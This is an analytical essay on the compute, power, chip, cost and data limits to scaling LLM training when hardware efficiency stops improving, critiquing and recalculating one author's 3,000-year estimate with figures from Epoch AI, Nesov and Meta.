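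Latency also grows with the distance between GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster that spans several buildings. Compared with two GPUs in the same rack, latency is 7 times as high between racks, 15 times as high between zones of a building and 30 times as high between buildings. Meta's engineers therefore keep each copy of the model in one building or zone, so that only the exchange of gradients between copies crosses the long links. A fleet of 300 million GPUs would need the same arrangement on a far larger scale.

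### What happens when the text runs short

All these estimates assume that the model trains on fresh text throughout. If developers had to reuse the same text many times, parallel training would become harder. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters repeatedly on small collections of text and found that they did best with unusually small batches. With the other settings tuned, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.98 with batches of about 262,000 tokens and 3.12 with batches eight times as large. The noisier gradients of small batches seem to keep the model from fitting too closely to text it has already seen.

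Min then treated GPUs and time as separate budgets. When there was time for only 8,000 steps, a large batch on 64 GPUs gave the lowest loss. When there was time for 32,000 steps, a small batch on 16 GPUs did better than a large one on 64. The extra GPUs were a disadvantage in the longer run because using them fully required a larger batch.

Min extrapolated to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text. The best result would take about 214 passes through the text and 340 million steps. At about 2.1 seconds a step on 6,144 H100s, the run would last 22.6 years. Splitting the model over eight times as many GPUs would make the run only 3.75 times as fast, cutting it to six years, and splitting it further gave no more speedup in Min's simulation. By the usual count of six operations per parameter per token, the run needs about $9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, less than twice Epoch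 AI's estimate for Grok 4. Min calls the example illustrative because it goes far beyond the models tested. Still, it suggests that a run with ordinary total compute could take decades because it needs so many steps.

### Hardware failures

More chips also mean more frequent breakdowns. According to *MoFa* (2025), Meta had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. That is about one every three hours, or one for every 50,000 hours of GPU time. At the same rate per GPU, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 30 minutes, a million would have one every 3 minutes, and Lu's 309 million would have one every 0.6 seconds. The one-year and 3,000-year plans would each have about 54 million failures in total.

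In ordinary training, every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next. One failure therefore stops the whole run, which restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. Salpekar and colleagues report that with 100,000 GPUs Meta had a failure every 18 minutes and needed up to 10 minutes to restart, which left only 44% of the time for training. If restarts still took 10 minutes, a cluster of 180,000 GPUs would fail as fast as it could restart. Their remedy is to stop only the copy of the model that contains the failed chip while the other copies keep training. In tests on about 98,000 GPUs, this cut the pause to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80%. They checked the effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs and found no significant loss.

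Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* reaches a more optimistic conclusion by looking at the time spent saving checkpoints. If saving takes $c$ seconds, failures come every $M$ seconds on average, and the developer saves every $t$ seconds, the share of time lost is

$$\frac{c}{t} + \frac{t}{2M}$$

The first term is the time spent saving and the second is the work lost since the last save. The best interval between saves is $t = \sqrt{2cM}$. For Llama 3, where a save took about 2.5 seconds, the best interval is 4 minutes, which loses about 2% of the training time. At about 70 million GPUs, saving a model of that size would take as long as the gap between failures. If the GPUs kept copies in one another's memory, the limit would be about 560 million. A developer with so many chips would train a much larger model, and Epoch AI finds no practical limit in that case. But these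 limits leave out the time needed to restart after a failure, which took up far more of Meta's training time than saving did.

Lu's one-year plan would therefore work only if each copy of the model could recover from failures separately. At Epoch AI's count of 12 bytes per parameter, each copy of a model with 180 trillion parameters would need at least about 27,000 H100s to fit in memory. At the failure rates Meta has seen, a group of that size would break down every one to two hours. If restarting took ten minutes, the group would lose between a tenth and a sixth of its time. That loss would be large but tolerable, although copies spread over more chips would lose more.

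In silent data corruption, a chip returns wrong results without warning and the run continues. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta traced six of Llama 3's interruptions to this cause and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Heavy use can expose defects that factory tests missed. At Llama 3's rate, 309 million GPUs would produce one detected case about every 40 seconds. In a run on 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from silent data corruption and related numerical errors to seven servers. Finding the cause took several hours to several days, so engineers could not investigate such faults one at a time at Lu's scale.

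### The longest sensible run

A long run has few of these problems. If 100,000 GPUs trained a model for 3,000 years, each step could take almost two minutes even with a batch of 4 million tokens, and the model would fit in about a quarter of the cluster's memory. The usual objection to a long run is that one started later, with better chips and methods, would overtake it.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this objection into a formula. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget, buys chips on the day the run starts, $S$, and must finish by a deadline, $T$. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate $g$, the compute the run can use is proportional to

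$$e^{gS}(T - S)$$

Starting later increases the first factor and reduces the second. Setting the derivative with respect to $S$ to zero gives

$$T - S = \frac{1}{g}$$

so the best run starts $1/g$ years before the deadline. If chips improve 1.4× a year, putting off a ten-year run by one year loses a tenth of its time but makes it 40% faster, so the delay is worth it. Putting off a two-year run by a year loses half its time for the same gain, which is a bad trade.

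The rate $g$ is the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement. For chips that improve 1.4× a year, $g$ is 0.34 and the longest sensible run is about 3 years. If algorithms also improve 3× a year, $g$ rises to 1.44 and the answer falls to about 8 months. Published estimates are similar:

| What grows | Combined growth a year | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2022 estimate | 1.3× | 3.6 years |
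| Chips and algorithms, 2022 estimate | 2.3× | 1.2 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets, 2022 estimate | 6.4× | 6.5 months |
| Chips and algorithms, Epoch AI's later estimate | 4× | 8.6 months |
| Nothing | 1× | no limit |

Epoch AI gives its later estimate a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

With no improvement, $g$ is zero and there is no limit on the length of a sensible run, but even very slow improvement sets one. If efficiency rose by 1% a year, the longest sensible run would be 100 years. Lu's 3,000-year run would make sense only if efficiency rose by less than a thirtieth of one percent a year.

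Growing budgets could also limit how long a training run should last, even if chips and algorithms stopped improving. In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues estimated that these budgets were growing about 2.8× a year. If a developer had to buy every chip at the start, that growth alone would make it better to delay any run that would last more than about a year. Epoch AI now thinks developers can add chips during a run with some engineering effort, in which case they have no reason to wait for more money.

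### How long runs last in practice

Developers don't seem to plan their runs this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, an online post, examined 95 past runs and found that the longest had lasted six months. The chips were on average 2.5 years out of date, and developers who chose longer runs didn't seem to give up better hardware. Most runs were so short that delaying them wouldn't have made a new generation of chips available, and companies could use their chips for something else afterwards. The post concludes that the formula's upper limits are plausible but that the formula is wrong about how developers decide. In a reply, someone at Epoch AI agreed that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late.

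Runs have been getting longer, though. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1 trained for 72 days and that GPT-4 may have taken about 100. It found that training time grew about 1.4× a year across 38 leading language models released since 2020. At that rate, runs would reach its 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a limit of one year instead and projects that runs will reach it around March 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would slow from 4.8× to 3.2× a year unless developers added chips faster.

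By contrast, Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, found in a couple of dozen production runs that developers now prefer to train moderately sized models for hours or days. Lockwood used to support very large training runs at Microsoft and now works for a storage company, whose customers may not be typical of the leading laboratories. Both findings could be true if the few largest runs were getting longer while most others got shorter.

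### What would limit a long run if nothing improved

If hardware stopped improving, a developer would have no better chips to wait for, but chips would still wear out. The table shows several ways to supply Lu's 309 million accelerator-years, assuming for illustration that a GPU lasts five years and each batch holds 4 million tokens.

| Length of run | GPUs running at once | GPUs bought in total | Time between failures | Time for each step |
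|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 309 million | 309 million | 0.6 seconds | 0.035 seconds |
| 5 years | 62 million | 62 million | 3 seconds | 0.18 seconds |
| 10 years | 31 million | 62 million | 6 seconds | 0.35 seconds |
| 100 years | 3.1 million | 62 million | 1 minute | 3.5 seconds |
| 3,090 years | 100,000 | 62 million | 30 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

The one-year plan requires five times as many chips as the others because each chip runs for only a fifth of its life, although the owner could sell the chips or use them for something else afterwards. Making a run longer than the chips' lifespan doesn't reduce the total number needed, and only spreads the purchases over more time. So if nothing improved, a run of about five years would have most of the advantages of a longer one. It would also fall just inside the efficient range that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated for H100s.

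The return investors could earn elsewhere also limits how long a training run should last. Suppose, generously, that a model's value grows in proportion to the compute used to train it. If investors could earn an annual return of $r$ elsewhere, the present value of a run lasting $T$ years on a fixed cluster is proportional to $Te^{-rT}$, which is highest when $T = 1/r$. The limit is therefore about 20 years at a 5% return and 10 years at 10%. It has the same form as the limit set by improving technology, with $r$ in place of $g$. If value grows more slowly than compute, the best run is shorter still.

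The developer would also give up the chance to sell something sooner. Under Lu's power law, 100,000 GPUs could reduce the loss from 1.0 to 0.80 within about 100 years if the model were sized for a century of training. That is more than 60% of the planned reduction in about 3% of the time. A model sized for 3,000 years would have been trained on only about a thirtieth of its text by then and would perform much worse than the smaller one. A company that needed income would train a series of models instead, and each would take chips or time away from the 3,000-year run.

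Finally, developers learn from each run how to do the next, and they often change a run partway through. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes runs lasting several months in which engineers continually update the data, algorithms and code. They kept one three-month run on 9,600 GPUs working productively for up to 97% of the time, partly by making it easy to undo a faulty change. Lockwood points out that a large run can look stable at first and later go wrong beyond repair, which is much better to discover after a few hours than after weeks. As a precaution, developers normally try smaller runs first. A trial at a tenth of the final size, preceded by one at a hundredth and so on, would add only about 11% to the total compute. On Lu's 100,000 GPUs, however, the trial at a tenth of the size would take about 300 years.

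## How far more spending alone could carry scaling

Lu's figure of 3,000 years holds power constant as well as efficiency, so the fleet never grows. In Lu's derivation, the compute completed by time $t$ is

$$C(t) = C_0 + \int_0^t E(\tau)\,P(\tau)\,d\tau$$

where $C_0$ is the compute of the first year, $E$ is efficiency and $P$ is power. Lu calls the result with constant $P$ an upper bound on progress, because interruptions and wasted power can only slow training down. That is right about interruptions, but developers have been adding power every year, and a growing fleet would easily beat the bound.

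Efficiency $E$ and power $P$ enter the integral in the same way, so growth in either has the same effect on compute. The no-improvement assumption fixes only $E$. If $P$ grows, the time needed falls from 3,000 years to about 15, and the limits become electricity, chips, money and text.

### How fast the fleet could grow

Epoch AI has split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three parts. The number of chips in the largest runs grew 1.69× a year, the length of the runs 1.53× and the speed of each chip 1.41×. The growth in the number of chips is the least certain, with a 10th to 90th percentile range of 1.50× to 1.91×. Utilisation may also have improved by about 1.1× a year, but only 22 models have enough data to estimate it.

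Without better hardware, scaling would have to come from using more chips if the training run already lasts a year, as Lu's does. If the number of chips grew 1.69× a year, a 3,090-fold increase would take about 15 years, or between 12 and 20 years across Epoch AI's range of growth rates. Starting from the 1.475 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 instead of Lu's 100,000 GPUs, reaching 309 million would take about ten years.

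Growth in the number of chips may understate what spending could do, because developers have also been paying more for each chip. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a forum post on the limits of scaling, estimates that the cost of a leading training system has grown about 2.35× a year. If chip designs and prices stayed fixed, all of that growth could go into buying more chips. OpenAI has expanded faster still. Its data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, or about 3× a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

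For comparison, Epoch AI summarizes recent growth in training compute as 4–5× a year and puts algorithmic progress at about 3× a year. Multiplying 4.5, the midpoint of the first range, by 3 gives a combined rate of about 13.5× a year.

| What keeps growing | Growth a year | Time to a 3,090-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1× | about 3,000 years |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 15 years |
| Spending on training systems, at fixed chip prices | 2.35× | 9 years |
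| Power, at OpenAI's rate from 2023 to 2025 | 3× | 7 years |
| Training compute, at its recent trend | 4.5× | 5 years |
| Training compute and algorithms | 13.5× | 3 years |

Most of the 3,000 years therefore comes from assuming that the fleet stays the same size. But none of these growth rates can continue indefinitely, and with hardware frozen, cost rises in proportion to compute. Nesov estimates the full cost of a large H100 cluster, including servers, networks and buildings, at about $45,000 a chip. The next table uses that price, 1.4 kW per chip, growth of 1.69× a year and Lu's exponent of 0.048.

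| Years from the start | H100s | Cost of the system | Power | Loss as a share of the starting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | $4.5 billion | 0.14 GW | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.4 million | $62 billion | 1.9 GW | 0.88 |
| 10 | 19 million | $860 billion | 27 GW | 0.78 |
| 15.3 | 309 million | $14 trillion | 430 GW | 0.68 |

Loss falls by about 12% in each five-year period, while the cost of the system rises almost 14-fold. Companies have already built systems as large as the one in the second row. The system in the third row would cost nearly as much as the world now invests in AI in a year, and the one in the fourth would cost about 16 times as much as the third.

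### Electricity

An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI finds that a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling also need electricity. That gives 1.4 kW per chip, or about 420 GW for 300 million chips. In its 2024 study of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI used a peak of 1.7 kW per chip, which would raise the total to 510 GW. The United States generated an average of 477 GW of electricity in 2023, so Lu's comparison with the electricity use of a continent is reasonable.

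Newer chips would reduce the total power needed. Colossus 2 draws 845 watts for each H100-equivalent, and at that rate 300 million H100-equivalents would need about 250 GW, excluding cooling. A forecaster who assumes hardware stops improving in late 2026 should use a figure close to this lower one.

Running Lu's fleet at 420 GW for a year would take about 3,700 terawatt-hours (TWh). The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that all the world's data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025. It expects this to double to 1,000 TWh by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The fleet would use between three and four times the 2030 figure.

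The gap looks smaller when measured by capacity. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports the IEA's estimate that data centres have about 120 GW of capacity now and will add another 120 GW before 2030. Lu's fleet would need less than twice that combined total of about 240 GW. The two comparisons differ because ordinary data centres use less than half of their rated capacity on average, while a training fleet would run almost all the time.

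Sites built specifically for AI are much smaller. The IEA tracks 93 of them, and their combined capacity rose from under 2 GW to about 17 GW in two years. They should reach about 50 GW when complete, roughly an eighth of what 300 million H100s would need. Some planned data centres will never open, because the plans in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grid can support.

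Building the power stations would cost much less than buying the chips. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that paying for new gas plants, including carbon capture and fuel, would add about 20% to the cost of a developer's H100s. Epoch AI expected this figure to reach 40% by 2030, because chips' performance per dollar was improving faster than their energy efficiency. If chips stopped improving, the figure would stay near 20%.

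Time is a bigger obstacle than money here. Between 2000 and 2010, the United States added a net 250 GW of gas power, or 25 GW a year. At that pace, 420 GW would take 17 years. New transmission lines typically take about ten years, and new power stations have recently waited an average of five years to connect to the grid. Epoch AI thought expanding beyond about 100 GW would take unprecedented effort. A developer could avoid some of these delays by spreading the chips across several countries or by generating power on site, but gas turbines are in short supply.

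### Chips and money

At about $30,000 each, 300 million H100s would cost $9 trillion. At Nesov's full price of $45,000 each, they would cost $13.5 trillion. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. At that rate, $13.5 trillion would be 13 or 14 years of AI investment.

The price could fall in two ways without any further improvement. Buyers could choose Nvidia's Blackwell systems, which by Nesov's estimates cost about $22,000 per H100-equivalent. That would bring the total down to $6.6 trillion. Sellers could also accept lower profits. According to a comment below Nesov's post, if 90% of an H100 server's price were profit, selling at cost would cut the full cost of a cluster by about 62%. That is a generous upper limit on the saving, which can be made only once.

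Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried in early 2024 to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, and Epoch AI reports that investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. But Epoch AI's economic model, GATE, implies that the best policy would be to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, nearly twice the price of Lu's fleet. Epoch AI calls that result dubious because nobody knows what the returns would be. The returns could be very large, because the world pays about $60 trillion a year for labour. If AI could do a quarter of that work, it could pay for the fleet within a year, but Lu's calculation doesn't show that a model with 32% lower loss could do that much work.

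If chips last five years, keeping 309 million H100-equivalents running takes about 62 million new ones a year. Sales should reach about 33 million in 2026 if recent growth continues, so doubling production from that level would eventually be enough. At Blackwell prices, 62 million a year would cost about $1.4 trillion annually.

But one developer would have to own all of them and use them for a single run. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the largest run could use about 26% of the world's stock of AI chips, after allowing for rival companies and chips that serve customers. At that share, the world would need about 1.2 billion H100-equivalents in total. Replacing them every five years would cost about $5 trillion a year, or nearly 5% of world output.

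AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario of very rapid AI progress, assumed that chip production would grow 1.65× a year up to the end of 2027, while each chip became 1.35× as efficient. If production kept growing at that rate but chips stopped improving, the world's stock would pass 300 million H100-equivalents in 2029 and 1.2 billion in 2032. By then companies would be buying more than 600 million a year for about $15 trillion. Spending alone could plausibly keep the trend going for a few more years, but by the early 2030s this would take a far larger share of the economy than investors have shown any sign of providing.

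The required spending looks even larger when compared with one company's. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a dated list of its findings, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and that this was growing about 4× a year. A $13.5 trillion fleet replaced every five years would cost $2.7 trillion a year before electricity, or almost 70 times Anthropic's current rate. If the money were available, three more years of fourfold growth would nearly close that gap.

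### Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study of how large training runs could become by 2030 estimated that a developer might have 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents available for training, with a median of 100 million. Lu's 300 million is within that range, although Lu describes the alternative to better efficiency as "unrealistically large GPU fleets". The top of the range would support a run of $5 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, slightly more than Lu's target requires.

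The two views conflict less than they seem to, because an H100-equivalent measures speed. Epoch AI assumed that the number of chips produced would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that new chips would be 44% faster each year. At those rates, if production started with H100s in 2024, the average chip in the 2030 stock would be as fast as five to seven H100s. So 400 million H100-equivalents would be about 60 million to 80 million physical chips. If designs had stopped improving in 2024, the same factories would have produced that many H100s, at most about a quarter of Lu's fleet. The median of 100 million would have fallen to fewer than 20 million.

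Epoch AI's estimate of power relies even more heavily on improvement. It extrapolated the recent trend to a run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP by 2030, about 5,000 times the size of Llama 3.1's. Llama's chips needed 27 MW, so a run 5,000 times as large would need 135 GW. Epoch AI reduced this to about 6 GW by assuming chips 4 times as energy-efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic that halved the power needed, and runs 3 times as long. Under a strict freeze, only the longer run would still be possible, so the same training would need 45 GW.

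That is the top of Epoch AI's range of 2 to 45 GW for the power one developer could gather from data centres across the United States. Lu's fleet would need more than nine times as much, so it falls outside the range for power, though it is within the range for chips. Taking all the limits together, Epoch AI concluded that runs of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would be possible by 2030, about a twentieth of what Lu's target needs.

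Slower growth would also reduce the share of chips available for training. Epoch AI assumed that a developer would use about 80% of its chips for training and the rest to serve earlier, smaller models. It derived that share from training compute growing 4× a year, which means last year's models take relatively little compute to serve. By the same rule, a developer whose compute grew only 1.7× a year could use about 63% of its chips for training.

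The study also estimated how many chips factories could make if money were unlimited. Analysts expected Nvidia to ship at most about 2 million H100s in 2024. Making that many would use only about 5% of the output of one advanced process at TSMC, which manufactures them. Devoting that entire process to H100s would produce about 40 million a year, and at that rate 309 million would take nearly eight years. Capacity was scarcer at two later stages: packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and the production of that memory. The IEA still lists both as bottlenecks in 2026 and expects them to persist for years.

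Growth in the supply of computing power has slowed since the surge that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI finds that the amount added each quarter grew about 6× a year in 2023 and has grown 2.5× a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Leading developers can still increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half. In its illustration, the top two developers start with a 20% share and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. They would have 40% of the stock after two and a half years and about 80% within five.

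After that, the developers could grow only as fast as the industry. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would require AI investment to more than double each year, even with better chips. Without better chips, purchases would eventually have to quadruple each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, they would exceed today's world output by 2031. Epoch AI concludes that compute can't keep growing at its present pace unless AI greatly accelerates the economy.

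### Text and other data

Text is the only input that a developer can't simply buy more of. Lu's target would need 3.6 quadrillion tokens, about 56 times the 65 trillion needed for the starting run. Even the starting run would need more text than either of the two recent datasets that Nesov cites, which contain 36 trillion tokens (for Alibaba's Qwen 3) and 40 trillion (for Meta's Llama 4 Scout).

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines cover, held about 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates. The figure could be as low as 100 trillion if developers used only existing collections, or as high as 3 quadrillion if they could also use private data. Epoch expected the web to grow by about half by 2030. The 500 trillion tokens, each used once, would support a training run of $8 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, about a fiftieth of Lu's.

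Much of that text is of little use. The filtering for FineWeb, a public collection of web text, removed about 85% of the original tokens. The same filtering would reduce the indexed web to about 75 trillion tokens.

Developers can train on the same text more than once. Nesov cites a 2023 study in which about five passes through a dataset worked nearly as well as five times as much fresh text, and further passes helped somewhat up to about 15. Lu's run needs 3.6 quadrillion tokens, which would take 48 passes through 75 trillion tokens. Fifteen passes would supply 1.1 quadrillion, less than a third of what it needs. The study's experiments used fewer than a trillion tokens, so nobody knows whether the same limits apply to the largest datasets.

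Repeating good text can still be better than adding poor text. In the same study, training twice on the half of a dataset that most resembled Wikipedia gave a better result than training once on the whole dataset. A developer short of text would therefore probably repeat its best sources many times and its worst ones rarely or never.

Mixture-of-experts models save compute but use up the supply of text faster. Nesov cites a January 2025 study which found that a model using an eighth of its parameters at a time needs about 3 times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and one using a thirty-second needs about 6 times as many. Starting from the ratio of 40 tokens per parameter that Meta found best for Llama 3, Nesov gets 240 for the sparser design. At that ratio, Lu's run would need about 12.5 quadrillion tokens. This is awkward for Lu, whose hypothetical model is a mixture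 of experts.

Images and video could add roughly 400 trillion tokens, almost as many as the indexed web. This uses Epoch AI's estimate that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and its guess that each image or second is worth 22 tokens, from a range of 2 to 290. Combining text, images, video, repetition and filtering, Epoch AI put the supply in 2030 at between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens. Lu's 3.6 quadrillion falls near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. But if the target is a lower loss on text, video helps only as much as training on it makes a model better at predicting words, and there is little research on how much it does.

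A developer could also use models to write training data to make up for the shortage of text, but this would take more compute. Epoch AI worked through one case, in which an existing model writes the text for a new one trained with ten times as much compute. Letting the older model reason step by step multiplies the compute needed for its output by ten, and Epoch AI had earlier estimated that this raises the quality of the output to that of a model trained with ten times the compute. Writing the text would then take about as much compute as training on it, so the total would double. For Lu's one-year plan, that would mean about 600 million GPUs instead of 300 million. A 3,090-fold increase would also require three or four such steps, each producing a model good enough to write the training text for the next.

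Epoch AI called this calculation very speculative. Models trained heavily on their own output can deteriorate, and how much filtering that output helps depends on the quality of the filter. Training on model output is most reliable in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the online publication Transformer, reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year but is still far below their spending on compute. Davidson, whose compute estimates were discussed earlier, told Transformer that the market would find a way around any shortage.

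The head of Trajectory Labs, a company that builds practice tasks for AI models, was more doubtful. The bottleneck in the company's work is human expertise. For example, tasks that train models to resist malicious instructions need specialists in attacking AI systems, whose supply is limited. This shortage matters more when the target is a set of abilities than when it is a given loss. A developer with unlimited money could buy all the existing text and still have to wait for experts to write down what they know.

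### Forecasts of slower growth

Even a developer with enough money would need time to spend it. Epoch AI defines lead time as the period from planning a new model to releasing it, and estimates how it grows with the size of the investment:

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent GPUs | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy GPUs | about half a year |
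| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power station | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | about 2 years |
| $300 billion | Have an advanced chip factory built | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to a project's lead time. Longer lead times slow growth because investors want to see what one system earns before they pay for one ten times as large, and they must wait longer to find out. On Epoch AI's trend, OpenAI's stock of compute would be worth $1 trillion around 2030, or about 2035 with longer lead times. Lu's fleet is three and a half tenfold increases beyond its starting cluster and would cost more than $10 trillion, so 15 years is probably too short even if the money could be found.

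Lead times can be shorter than these. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, when similar projects usually took one to two years. A government that treated AI as a wartime project could build power stations, factories and data centres at the same time without waiting for returns. A freeze in chip design might even help, since a factory that never became obsolete could recover its costs over decades. Epoch AI still expects a slowdown, but accepts that the effect may be smaller than its best guess.

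Nesov reaches a similar conclusion from the cost of training systems alone. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The largest systems of 2024 had about 100,000 H100s and cost $4 billion to $5 billion. OpenAI's site in Abilene was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, at a cost of $22 billion to $28 billion. Across these systems, computing power grew about 3.55× a year. If costs kept growing at the same rate, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thinks is barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which probably won't happen unless AI is far more capable by then.

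If spending on the largest systems stops growing after 2028, Nesov expects compute to grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.4× a year. Training systems would become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. Natural text would run short in the same period, so Nesov expects the second increase to improve models less than the first.

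A commenter thought this too pessimistic and suggested that chip production might keep growing 1.3× a year while chips improved 1.2×, for a combined rate of 1.56×. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045. The 1.3× growth requires spending to keep rising, which Nesov's main projection rules out. Under either projection, compute growth would slow in the way that *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates would cause delays of several years.

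In Nesov's scenario, spending stops growing while hardware keeps improving, which is the reverse of the no-improvement assumption. At 1.4× a year, Lu's 3,090-fold increase would take about 24 years. If hardware stopped improving too, compute could still grow for a while as new chips joined the old ones. If each chip lasted five years, buying 33 million H100-equivalents a year would raise the number in service to about 165 million by 2030, after which new chips would only replace worn-out ones. That total is a little over three times the stock at the end of 2026, enough to lower loss by about 5% according to Lu's exponent.

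## What changes when efficiency improves again

Without new chips or methods, a cluster of fixed size adds the same amount of compute every year, so a target 3,090 times away takes about 3,000 years. Lu compares this with a cluster that draws the same power but keeps getting more efficient. If efficiency starts at $E_0$ and doubles $\gamma$ times a year, it reaches $E_0 2^{\gamma t}$ after $t$ years. At constant power $P_0$, the compute added by then is

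$$\Delta C = \int_0^t E_0 P_0\, 2^{\gamma \tau}\, d\tau = E_0 P_0\, \frac{2^{\gamma t} - 1}{\gamma \ln 2}$$

The cluster's first year of training supplied $E_0 P_0$ times one year. If we use that year's compute as the unit, the total so far is 1 plus the fraction on the right. The power law then gives the loss as a share of the starting loss:

$$R(t) = \left(1 + \frac{2^{\gamma t} - 1}{\gamma \ln 2}\right)^{-\kappa}$$

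Solving for the time needed to reach a compute multiple $M$ gives

$$t = \frac{\log_2\left(1 + \gamma \ln 2\,(M - 1)\right)}{\gamma}$$

Suppose efficiency quadruples every year, so that $\gamma$ is 2. The cluster does 2.2 units of work in the first year, 8.7 in the second and about 2,200 in the sixth. It completes nearly all of the 3,090 units in six years, and does three-quarters of that work in the sixth. Each quadrupling of compute still cuts the loss by 6.4%, so the loss falls at a steady rate even though the returns to compute are as poor as before.

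Because $M$ is inside a logarithm, the time required also depends much less on the target and the exponent. With exponents from 0.067 down to 0.040, Lu's target would take about 320 to 15,000 years with no improvement, but only 4.4 to 7.2 years with $\gamma$ at 2. Even the multiple of 11 million from assuming a floor of 0.5 nats would take only 12 years. A floor above the target would still make the target unreachable.

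The equation adds up all the compute since the start, as if it all went into training one model. Lu intends it to describe successive projects that build on one another, but developers often start a new model from scratch. If only a final one-year run counted, and its efficiency stayed fixed from its first day, reaching the target would take 6.8 years instead of 6.0. The difference is small because most of the compute comes at the end.

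### Baseline, Turtle and Hare

Lu illustrates the equation with three imaginary developers who all aim for a loss of 0.68. Baseline has 100,000 GPUs and doubles its efficiency every two years, the pace of Moore's Law, the historical trend in the number of transistors on a chip. Turtle has 10,000 GPUs and doubles its efficiency three times a year. Hare has 150,000 and doubles it twice a year. Each first trains for a year, which gives a developer with $n$ times as many GPUs as Baseline a starting loss of $n^{-0.048}$.

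| Developer | GPUs | $\gamma$ | Starting loss in Lu's paper | Starting loss, recalculated | Years in Lu's paper | Years, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100,000 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20 | 20.1 |
| Turtle | 10,000 | 3 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Hare | 150,000 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 5 | 5.7 |

Hare's printed starting loss is too low. A fleet 1.5 times the size of Baseline's starts at 0.98 nats, and starting at 0.95 would take about 290,000 GPUs. With the correct figure, Turtle finishes about five months before Hare, using a fifteenth as many chips.

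Lu also describes Turtle's efficiency as "tripling annually", but three doublings a year multiply it by eight. If it tripled each year, $\gamma$ would be about 1.58 and Turtle would need 9.5 years.

The comparison depends on Turtle improving faster than Hare, and the paper gives no strong reason why the smaller developer would. If Hare could match Turtle's rate, for example by copying published methods, it would finish in 4.0 years. Its fifteenfold advantage in chips would then save only 1.3 years.

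### How fast chips improve

For a cluster with fixed power, the relevant rate is the growth in operations per joule. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems built between 2019 and early 2025. In the trend fitted to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating, operations per joule grew 1.34× a year, almost entirely because of better chips.

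Other measures give somewhat different rates:

| Measure | Growth a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed per chip, AI chips generally | 1.38× | 1.28–1.48× |
| 16-bit speed per chip, leading supercomputers | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× |
| Operations per joule, leading supercomputers | 1.34× | not given |
| Operations per joule, leading chips | 1.4× | not given |
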